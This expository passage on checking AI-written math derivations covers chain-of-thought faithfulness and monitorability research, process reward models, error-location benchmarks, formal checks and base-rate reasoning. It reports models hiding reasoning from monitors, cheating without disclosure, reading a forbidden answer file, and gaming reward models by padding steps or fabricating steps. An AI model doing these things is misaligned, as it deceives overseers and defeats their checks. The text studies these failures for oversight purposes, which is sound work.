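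The researchers tested the training on three models whose chains of thought had become less revealing, for example because earlier training had compressed them or had taught the model to hide things from a monitor. The chains of thought became more revealing in all three models. In models without this damage, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict from the chain of thought.

This reward does not by itself make errors easier to find. The elimination with the lost minus sign leads to (7, -2, 1), so a reader can predict the wrong answer exactly from the steps. Such text helps a reader predict the model's output, but the reader still has to check whether that output is correct.

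### How to test whether steps are faithful

Nobody can judge faithfulness from the page alone, because it depends on what happened inside the model. Researchers test it by changing something and observing how the model responds.

One way to test whether a model uses its chain of thought is to edit the text. Suppose a model solving the running system has written (0 1 2 | 0) as its second row, and an experimenter changes this to (0 1 3 | 0) and lets the model continue. If the model then answers that the system has no solution, it used the altered row. If it still answers (1, 2, -1), it may have worked out the answer some other way, or it may have corrected the row without showing the correction. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind, in which they added mistakes to the text or cut it short. They found that models relied on their written steps much more for some tasks than for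 others.

A second method is to change the question. The experimenter might add, "I think the answer is (7, -2, 1)." Suppose the model then reaches this answer by dropping a minus sign during elimination, and doesn't mention the remark. The steps it shows have left out the real cause of the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct option was always (A). The models often chose (A) on the next question too, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. This method can detect only omitted causes that the experimenter introduced.

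A third method is to trace the computation inside the model. Tracing showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not add two numbers by the digit-carrying method given in its explanation.

Overseers often don't need a model's chain of thought to be fully faithful. They may only want it to reveal misbehaviour, such as tampering with a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which one can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain of thought can leave out most of the arithmetic and still be useful for monitoring.

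*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, includes three kinds of test, which check whether a monitor, usually another model, can detect the effect of a changed input, recognise whether the monitored model used a valid route to a known solution, and predict properties of the output. The score is the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that passed everything would score 0, whereas a rater who accepts everything gets 0.5 on v<sub>bal</sub>.

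### The evidence in late 2026

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chain of thought can work much better than watching only what the model does. But researchers have warned that this may not last. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote that the method misses some misbehaviour, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might weaken it.

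Newer tests support the warning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The research behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

One of these properties is how much a model needs to write down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the tests, in which the institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had solved only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and the models did not take that long.

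The other main property is how well a model can control what it writes. The institute told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, and recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 points out that these models were following explicit instructions, so the findings do not show how often models leave content out unprompted.

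OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes of both trends. Models reason better without written steps if their base model predicts text more accurately (has a lower perplexity), and some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI regards both abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

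Lower perplexity is one of developers' main goals when they build a base model, so the first trend will be hard to avoid. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a blog post that collects evidence from several sources, argues that the link is consistent and that all leading developers should publish their figures.

The evidence on control is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their chains of thought, and that in two families of open models this ability declined with further training. The November finding that reinforcement learning can increase this ability seems to conflict with that decline. The type of training may affect it more than the amount.

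Neither ability proves that a particular chain of thought is unfaithful. A model that could solve a problem without writing anything may still write out exactly what it does. OpenAI's tests of Astra provide more direct evidence. *Astra is hard to monitor* includes a passage from the model's system card, which reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

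These results matter for textbook mathematics because one of the best reasons to believe a chain of thought is that the model needed to write it. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing intermediate steps, part of the calculation has to happen in the text. Astra solved contest problems without writing, and those take a student far longer than the few minutes needed for a three-by-three system. The comparison is rough, because long row reductions and contest problems make different demands. Still, when a leading model writes out an elimination for a small system, a reader has little reason to assume that the model needed to.

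### What an unfaithful derivation can still prove

A valid derivation proves its answer regardless of how the model found it, because row operations preserve the solutions. A reader who has checked every row therefore does not have to trust the model.

This guarantee covers only the answer. Suppose two models produce the same correct elimination of the running system. One worked out each row as it wrote. The other found (1, 2, -1) in an answer file it was not supposed to open, then wrote the elimination to match. Because the pages are identical, a reader cannot tell from them which model worked out the answer.

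An overseer can safely accept both pages if the only task is to approve this answer, but taking them as evidence of honest work would be a mistake about the second model. On the next problem, that model may look for another file, or fail if there is none. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models in the UK institute's tests often broke the rules without mentioning it in their chains of thought.

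Even if a model is rewarded for valid steps, the derivation it writes may not be how it found its answer. The reward depends on the text, so it encourages the model to write valid derivations whether or not it uses them.

Even a perfectly faithful elimination would reveal little about a model's aims. The row operations show which rows the model subtracted, but they don't depend on why it is solving the system or what it would do if nobody checked. Aims are more likely to show in choices, such as whether to open the answer file, how much effort to make, or what to report when a method fails. An overseer who wants to learn about a model's aims needs a record of those choices, including the model's actions.

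## Can software check the steps instead?

Software can check a row reduction exactly, because the rules are precise enough to program. Most mathematical writing is less formal, so developers also train language models to judge steps written in ordinary prose. The best models now detect most errors in short, clean solutions, but they are worse at locating them. A model trained against such a checker can also learn to exploit it.

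### How a process reward model scores steps

A process reward model estimates the probability that each step of a derivation is correct. To build one, developers split derivations into steps, collect a label for each step, and train the model to predict the labels.

Splitting is easiest if the writer cooperates. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line. The derivation with slip A, where the writer computes 4 - 2 as 3, would then have four steps:

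1. Row 2 minus twice row 1 gives (0 1 3 | 0).
2. Row 3 minus three times row 1 gives (0 1 3 | -1).
3. The new row 3 minus the new row 2 gives (0 0 0 | -1).
4. The last row means 0 = -1, so the system has no solution.

Only step 1 contains a miscalculation. Steps 3 and 4 inherit it, while step 2 doesn't depend on it at all.

Researchers label such steps in different ways. Lightman and colleagues asked people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and used labels only up to the first incorrect step. Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake. They labelled every step before it correct and every step from it onwards incorrect, because their label recorded whether all the steps so far were correct. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians judge every step, and counted a step as incorrect if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier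 mistake.

Human labels are expensive, so many developers sample continuations instead. A model receives the derivation up to a given step and finishes it several times, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give two ways to turn K continuations into a label:

soft label = continuations that reach the right answer / K
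hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

Suppose a model continues the slip A derivation eight times from each step. After each of steps 1 and 2, two of the eight continuations go back and repair the row. After step 3, the impossible equation leads three of the eight to repair it. The derivation ends at step 4 with a wrong answer.

| Step | Lightman and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues | Pandit and colleagues | Soft label | Hard label |
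|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.25 | Correct |
| 2 | No label | Wrong | Correct | 0.25 | Correct |
| 3 | No label | Wrong | Wrong | 0.375 | Correct |
| 4 | No label | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Wrong |

The hard label for the only miscalculation is "correct", because a continuation that repairs the mistake counts as evidence that the step is right. Zhang and Graf do not penalise errors carried over from earlier steps, so marking the steps their way would give yet another column, with only step 1 wrong.

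During training, the model reads the derivation and predicts a label at the end of each step. For a label *y* and a score *r*, the penalty is

−[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)].

If the model gives step 1 a score of 0.9, the penalty is 2.30 when the label is 0 and 0.11 when the label is 1. Training reduces the penalty, so the human label of 0 would train the model to lower this score, and the hard label of 1 would train it to raise the score further. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains on the percentages themselves, which would set a target of 0.25.

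To compare whole derivations, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Others take the lowest score or the average. Suppose a good scorer gives the four steps 0.2, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. The product (0.15) and the minimum (0.2) both expose the error, but the average (0.74) largely hides it. However, the product also falls as derivations get longer. Thirty correct steps that each score 0.97 have a product of only 0.40, but a minimum of 0.97.

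### Choosing among many attempts

The early experiments used process reward models to choose one solution out of many. Uesato and colleagues had a model write 96 solutions to each grade-school problem. When they chose a solution with the most common answer, 11.4% of the chosen solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. When a process reward model chose, the figure was 3.5%. A scorer trained only on whether final answers were right came close, at 4.4%. Its scores matched people's judgments of the steps more closely than they matched the answer labels it was trained on. These figures are imprecise because the people who rated the steps often disagreed. The researchers discarded about a fifth of their training data for this and similar reasons.

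Lightman and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with a version of GPT-4, harder competition problems and 800,000 step labels. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, their process reward model picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent American school exams and competitions, with 100 solutions per question, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two scorers were trained on different data, but the one trained on step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

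These percentages measure how often the final answer is right, so they show that the scores help to choose a solution, but not how often the scorer finds the wrong step.

Later scorers have not always done so well. Xie and colleagues compared several by using each to choose among eight solutions per problem. Averaged over four sets of problems, the best scorer's choice was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the most common answer. Math-Shepherd, a scorer trained on sampled continuations, was right 71.9% of the time, slightly worse than the 72.7% from taking a single solution.

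### Locating the first wrong step

ProcessBench directly tests how well a checker finds errors, using 3,400 solutions written by 12 models. The checker must identify the earliest wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar test for science and logic, also requires only the earliest error, because it is hard to say whether a later step that uses a false result is itself wrong.

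The usual score, called F1, combines two rates. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions for which the checker names the right step, and *b* the share of correct solutions that it passes. Then

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

The second rate, *b*, is one minus the false alarm rate. The first, *a*, is stricter than a detection rate, because a checker that flags the wrong line gets no credit. A checker that passes everything has *b* = 1 and *a* = 0, so it scores 0.

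*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists ProcessBench scores for about 20 models. The highest score is 87.9 out of 100, from o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The paper's own process reward model, from November 2026, scores 75.8. Unlike most such models, it can use the steps that come after the one it is judging. In the paper's analysis, a scorer placed 37.6% of errors in the wrong step without the later steps, and 15.7% with them. Seeing later steps might help with slip A, since the impossible last row is a reason to recheck the subtractions.

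Scores fall sharply on harder material. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Labelling them took more than 500 hours of human work. Of the 29 checkers tested, GPT-5 was the best at locating the first error, scoring 69.7. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. Weak checkers marked nearly every step correct. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, and the paper's figures imply that it passed about 98% of the correct solutions and located the error in about 1% of the flawed ones.

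GPT-5 scored much higher, 89.5, when it only had to judge whether a solution contained any error. Sutrisno AB and colleagues saw the same gap in their trainee teachers, who could tell that ChatGPT's answer was wrong but not where. The gap persists in newer models. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that, in artificial derivations of seven to ten steps, Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly but identified the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of derivations.

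A checker's performance also depends on its prompt. On the Hard2Verify solutions, *Reasoning Jury* reports a score of 83.9 for GPT-5.4 at judging individual steps, slightly below the 85.8 that Pandit and colleagues got from the older GPT-5 with a different prompt. According to *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, better prompts let a small model, Qwen3.5-35B, check proofs about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

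AI models that check proofs can accept invalid ones or reject valid ones, and the balance varies by model. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, while a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted 251 invalid proofs but rejected only 17 valid ones. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's mistaken rejections came from being too strict, which resembles the mathematicians' disagreement about how much a proof has to spell out.

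### Student work, with and without the solution

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether language models find errors better when given a reference solution, which teachers usually have when they mark homework. Six models had to locate the first wrong step in 1,002 attempts at grade-school problems and 2,077 attempts at competition problems. The paper calls all of these student solutions, but a model wrote the competition ones, which come from the data of Lightman and colleagues.

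| Model | School problems | With reference solution | Competition problems | With reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 19.6% | 24.1% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1% | 58.0% | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 24.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 21.9% | 28.5% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 42.5% | 49.7% |

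Guessing would have located 18.3% of the errors in the school problems and 9.5% in the competition problems. The reference solution usually helped, but the best model still missed about a third of the errors in the school problems and half in the competition problems.

The reference solution may take a different route from the student's, so that no two lines correspond. Srivatsa and colleagues had each model first rewrite the reference to follow the student's approach. This helped most of the models, and raised Llama3-70B from 49.5% to 61.3% on the school problems, but it made Qwen2.5-72B-Math worse. Although that model could solve the problem on its own, it often left the student's error in place and added false steps later to reach the known answer. Across the models, being able to solve a problem had little to do with being able to locate the mistake in someone else's attempt.

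All six models are now old. In October 2026, *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5, on engineering problems about trusses (frameworks of bars). Finding the forces in the bars means solving linear equations, so the problems are close to linear algebra. The researchers took correct solutions and planted one error in each. In 163 of them, they reversed signs in an early equation, which made every force calculated from it wrong, much as the rows are after slip A. In another 52, they swapped tension and compression. Every model identified the step with the error in at least 90% of the cases of each kind, and Claude Opus 5 did so in all 215.

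This is a large improvement, but the predictable position of the errors made the task easier. The sign error was always in step 1, and the other error was in step 2 in 49 of the 52 solutions. A model that had learned to flag the first step would have done well. The solutions were also neatly typed and contained one error each, whereas real homework may skip steps or contain several errors.

The models differed much more on correct work. Apostolakis and colleagues had a simulated student insist that a correct solution was wrong and ask where the mistake was. On problems the model had solved itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution in 1.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 50%. The researchers did not ask a neutral question about correct work, so we don't know how often the models would reject it without being told it was wrong. A student who wants a derivation checked should probably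 ask whether it is correct rather than where the error is.

### Bad labels and shared mistakes

Labels from sampled continuations are often wrong. Xie and colleagues used seven models to write continuations and found that the resulting hard labels matched human labels on only 61 to 67% of steps. The largest model did no better than the smallest. A strong model can reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and a weak one can make a mistake after a right step. When a second model discounted continuations that had explicitly corrected the step, agreement rose to 71% at best. A scorer trained on the raw labels scored 30.4 on ProcessBench, while one trained on labels with this correction and others scored 57.4. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low ProcessBench score for a scorer trained on automatic labels.

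Another approach is to have a model check each step many times. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) took the majority verdict of 16 checks per step. It agreed with their own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A scorer trained on the majority verdicts did slightly better on ProcessBench than one trained on labels from a checker that was given the right answer (67.5 compared with 66.4). Having the answer biased that checker, which tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong.

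Continuation labels also depend on right answers coming from right steps. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems. The answer was right in 117 cases (80.1%), but the reasoning was sound in only 58 (39.7%). On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, none of them by sound reasoning. If continuations have the same flaw, a step can get a good label because a lucky guess followed it.

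A checker may also share the writer's misconceptions. If both treat matrices like numbers, the checker will accept (AB)² = A²B², and repeating the check 16 times may give the same wrong answer each time. Voting across repeated checks filters out random mistakes but not those a model makes every time. A checker from a different developer helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the writer's.

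### When a model trains against the scorer

A score that works well on ordinary solutions can fail once a model is trained to maximise it. Rahman and colleagues plot one such failure, for a reward called self-certainty that other researchers had proposed. It rewards a model for being confident in its own output, so it needs neither an answer key nor a separate checker. The reward rose steadily throughout training, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems collapsed after about 150 steps because the model had learned to write wrong answers confidently.

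Process reward models can be fooled in similar ways. In one experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the model attempted the problem and then added an unrelated one that it could solve. The reward model gave full marks for the added problem, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. Format rules, such as allowing exactly one final answer, stopped this.

Another reward combined the share of correct steps with an overall verdict:

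reward = 0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a scorer that forgives inherited errors marks the slip A derivation. Three of its four steps count as correct, so the reward is 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the writer instead gives each of the 12 new matrix entries its own step and then states the conclusion, 12 of 13 steps are correct and the reward is 0.37. The derivation is no better, and its answer is still wrong. Rahman and colleagues saw a model do this, with one solution growing from 19 steps to 39 during training as it broke simple additions into several parts. With a third reward, which divided by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step.

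The scorer was still useful once the researchers had closed these loopholes. A model trained on the scorer's overall verdicts averaged 47.4% on six sets of competition problems, compared with 43.9% for a model trained with the answer key. However, the researchers found the loopholes by testing the model on problems with known answers, so a developer without such problems could have missed them.

### Recomputing the steps with computer algebra

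A computer algebra system manipulates numbers and formulas by fixed rules, so it can check a row reduction without labels or training. For each step, a program applies the stated operation to the current matrix and compares the resulting row with the written one. In step 1 of the slip A derivation, it gets (0 1 2 | 0) and reports that the third entry should be 2. It accepts steps 2 and 3 because they follow from the rows as written. If the program uses exact fractions and reads the derivation correctly, it catches every slip and raises no false alarms.

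*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws the same distinction between a learned judge, which predicts whether a step is right, and a programmed check, which tests it. A learned judge can be exploited, a risk that answer keys were meant to remove. Apostolakis and colleagues used programmed checks to make their answer key. They solved every truss twice, once with exact symbols and once numerically, and kept a problem only if the two sets of forces matched.

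Reading the derivation is the difficult part. A phrase like "eliminating x from the other equations" leaves out which multiples of which rows the writer subtracted. A language model can translate the prose into operations for the program, but it may also correct an error in the derivation as it translates, and the program will then approve a derivation that differs from the original. The problem disappears if the writer gives a reason for every line. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a short logic proof in which each line is labelled with its rule and the earlier lines it uses. A row reduction with labelled operations is already close to this.

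The program also has built-in assumptions. SymPy, a free computer algebra system, treats letters as ordinary numbers by default, so a student who types in A and B as plain symbols will find that (AB)² and A²B² are equal. The two expressions differ only after the student declares that A and B do not commute, and a student who believes the false rule has no reason to do that. Such systems can also miss special values of a parameter, as ChatGPT did. A program that checks rows also does not evaluate a tutor's explanation of why the method works.

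### Comparing repeated answers

Comparing several answers to the same question needs no special software. KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math* describes a 2024 experiment in which Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari asked ChatGPT each problem ten times and took the most common answer.

| Subject | Errors, single answer | Errors, most common of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Basic algebra | 25% | 0% |
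| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

Voting among several attempts works when the wrong answers differ. If one attempt at the running system makes slip A and another makes slip B, they end with "no solution" and (7, -2, 1) respectively, and neither outvotes several attempts that reach (1, 2, -1). The right answer can win without a majority. Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake, as GPT-5.1 did on some of the physics questions in Deutsch and Oca's survey. Repeated mistakes may also explain the weaker result in statistics.

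If two derivations reach the same answer, that is evidence that the answer is correct but only indirect evidence that the steps are valid, because both derivations may contain an invalid step. If the answers differ, at least one derivation is wrong, and the reader still has to find the line with the error.

Agreement among a model's own answers also makes a poor training reward. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for matching the most common answer among its own 16 attempts. At first, it improved about as fast as a model trained with the answer key. After 150 training steps its accuracy collapsed, because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward.

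### Formal proof in Lean

Lean offers the strongest check of a derivation. A person or a model writes a statement and its proof in the Lean language, and a small program called the kernel confirms that every inference follows from a fixed set of logical rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it looks. *LeanTutor* (2026) describes a proof tutor built on this idea, in which a language model talks to the student and a theorem prover does the reasoning.

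Until recently, the main obstacle was writing the formal proof. In *FormalProofBench* (March 2026), the best model produced valid formal proofs for 33.5% of graduate-level problems and took over an hour on each. By October, OpenAI was supplying Lean proofs for many of its research results. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a less demanding, partly formal method that rewrites a prose proof as separate modules and has a model check each one. Each check is smaller, but it still relies on the model's judgment.

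Lean settles only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not say what its author meant. Here is a Lean version of slip A's conclusion:

```
theorem no_solution : ¬ ∃ x y z : ℕ,
    x + 2*y + z = 4 ∧
    2*x + 5*y + 4*z = 8 ∧
    3*x + 7*y + 6*z = 11 := by
  rintro ⟨x, y, z, h1, h2, h3⟩
  omega
```

The first four lines state that no x, y and z satisfy the three equations. The last two prove it using `omega`, a tool that handles equations between whole numbers. The running system has the solution (1, 2, -1), but the proof is valid because the symbol ℕ restricts the unknowns to 0, 1, 2 and so on, which rules out z = -1. With ℤ, the symbol for all integers, the statement would be false and would have no proof.

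A reader who wants to know whether the system in the running example has a solution can therefore skip the proof but must read every letter of the statement carefully. This takes a minute for three equations, but it took a committee of experts for OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, because the formal statement had to capture what physicists and mathematicians mean by a quantum field theory. The first version of that statement was too weak, and checking the proof would not have revealed this, since the proof did establish the statement as written.

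## How much trust does a passed check justify?

A derivation that has passed a check is less likely to be wrong than one nobody has checked, but sometimes only slightly. How much less likely depends on how often derivations contain errors, how often the checker catches those errors, and how often the checker flags a correct derivation as wrong. These rates are not fixed. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and the errors that remain after a check are mostly the ones the checker finds hardest to see.

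### Calculating the remaining risk

Let *p* be the base rate of wrong derivations, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. A wrong derivation passes if the checker misses it, so wrong derivations that pass make up a share *p*(1 − *d*) of the whole pile. Correct derivations that pass make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The chance that a derivation is wrong even though it passed is therefore

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

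| Base rate | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Wrong among those that pass | Wrong among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0% | 8.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 92.1% | 21.1% | 1.1% | 33% |
| 1% | 92.1% | 21.1% | 0.1% | 4% |

The detection and false alarm rates are only illustrative. They come from the experiments in which learners used a statistics chatbot (top row) and engineering students judged physics solutions (other rows). The statistics experiment gave no false alarm rate, so the top row uses an assumed rate of zero.

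With a detection rate of 15%, 85 wrong derivations in every 1,000 pass, along with all 900 correct ones. The risk that a derivation is wrong falls only from 10% before the check to 8.6% after it passes, so someone who reads this way should trust a solution only slightly more after reading it. At the engineering students' rates, the risk would fall to 1.1%.

If only 1% of derivations are wrong, one that the same students pass has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but most of their objections would be mistaken. Of 10,000 derivations, they would flag 92 of the 100 wrong ones and about 2,090 of the 9,900 correct ones. A student who thinks a very accurate tutor has made a mistake should therefore check again before concluding that the tutor is wrong.

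The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of wrong derivations for each correct one. A pass multiplies the odds by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which is about a tenth for the engineering students. For someone who flags 14% of all derivations at random, *d* and *f* are equal, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged. If the reader makes no mistakes, substituting an answer into every original equation catches every triple that is not a solution, so a pass reduces the odds to zero.

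Base rates can be even lower than 1%. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a British trial in which human tutors found five errors in 3,617 messages. One message asked a student how they had got 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor changed the 2 to 3 before sending it. A checker with the engineering students' rates would have flagged about 767 messages to catch four or five wrong ones. The tutors may have missed some errors, so the true base rate may be higher.

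### Longer derivations

The base rate usually rises with the derivation's length. If each step has a 0.5% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, then *n* steps are all correct with probability 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 98.5% for the three subtractions in the running system and 61% for 100 steps. False alarms accumulate in the same way. A checker who wrongly rejects one correct step in 200 would flag 39% of flawless 100-step derivations.

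In practice, errors tend to cluster. For example, the models in LinAlg-Bench failed nearly every five-by-five eigenvalue problem but made far fewer errors on matrix rank. At the same average error rate per step, clustering means that more derivations have no errors and the rest have more errors each.

Repeated attempts at a problem are not independent either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, solved competition problems in 27% of its attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost always failed on 44 of the 128 problems.

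### People miss more errors when errors are rare

The table uses the same detection rate for base rates of 10% and 1%, but a person's detection rate may change with the base rate. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found this low-prevalence effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

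If the base rate of errors is 1% and the check raises no false alarms, missing 30% of errors instead of 7% raises the risk of an error after a pass from 0.07% to 0.30%. That is still below the 1% risk before the check. Errors can therefore be harder to catch when they are rare and still leave less risk overall.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (g = -1.80), but they were not significantly worse at telling images with a target from images without one. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

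A checker's reluctance to flag derivations makes a pass weaker evidence that a derivation is correct. Suppose a checker flags derivations when its suspicion exceeds a threshold. Suspicion follows a bell curve for both correct and wrong derivations, with the average for wrong ones two standard deviations higher. A threshold halfway between the averages catches 84% of wrong derivations and falsely flags 16% of correct ones. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation lowers these rates to 50% and 2%. The checker still distinguishes wrong derivations from correct ones equally well, but a pass now only halves the odds of an error, instead of dividing them by about five.

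These experiments used images, so it is uncertain how far they apply to mathematics. A reader who recalculates 4 - 2 gets 2 no matter how rare errors are, and reluctance to report an error should matter little once the reader has seen a clear contradiction. But when errors are rare, the reader could be less likely to do the subtraction at all. Rarity may also affect less clear-cut judgments, such as whether a proof leaves out too much.

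A reader's attention can wander from a derivation even though it stays on the page. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening images also stay visible until the expert moves on. Inattention may be a bigger problem than limited viewing time. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

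However, Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Students seldom get such feedback on their judgments of a tutor. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people widened a category as its members became rarer, which is the opposite effect. A reader who rarely sees a real error might similarly start objecting to harmless steps.

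Half of the solutions in the engineering survey were wrong, which is also the usual share of trials that contain a target in the easier condition of a visual search experiment. If the effect carries over to checking derivations, the rate of missed errors in the bottom row of the table is too low and the rate of false alarms is too high.

Researchers have had trouble finding a remedy. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

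Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tried something similar with people who label images of blood cells. Of the cells they had to label, 20% were cancerous. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of their feedback images showed them than when only 20% did. A company could likewise give its overseers regular feedback on derivations with known errors. However, in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test images with known answers did not improve sensitivity over screening every image twice.

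### Relying on a system that is usually right

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too rarely and so missing its failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* says that it affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is very reliable. The paper cites an experiment in which people noticed more failures when a system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) adds that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. A student trying to learn a method and finish the homework has competing tasks of this kind.

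Checking less is sometimes reasonable, because checking takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when checking is worthwhile for an AI model reviewing financial figures that another AI had drafted. Looking up a line took 3 minutes, and missing an error lost 10 hours. Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the drafts contained an error. The reviewer did check more when the researchers told it that errors were more common, although not in the way their theory predicted. A missed error may make a student get an exam question wrong, but one missed by an overseer could affect every later user, so the overseer has reason to keep checking at much lower error rates.

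People can also trust automation too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that they often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and overreact to its first mistake. A tutor that makes one obvious mistake could therefore lose a student's trust for a while, even if its other solutions are correct.

People also accept wrong answers from systems that are often wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which a model had answered incorrectly. One form of help from the model raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had answered correctly. On the others, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The rarity of errors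 and long experience with a reliable system cannot fully explain these results. The participants may not have known enough to disagree.

### A second checker with the same blind spots

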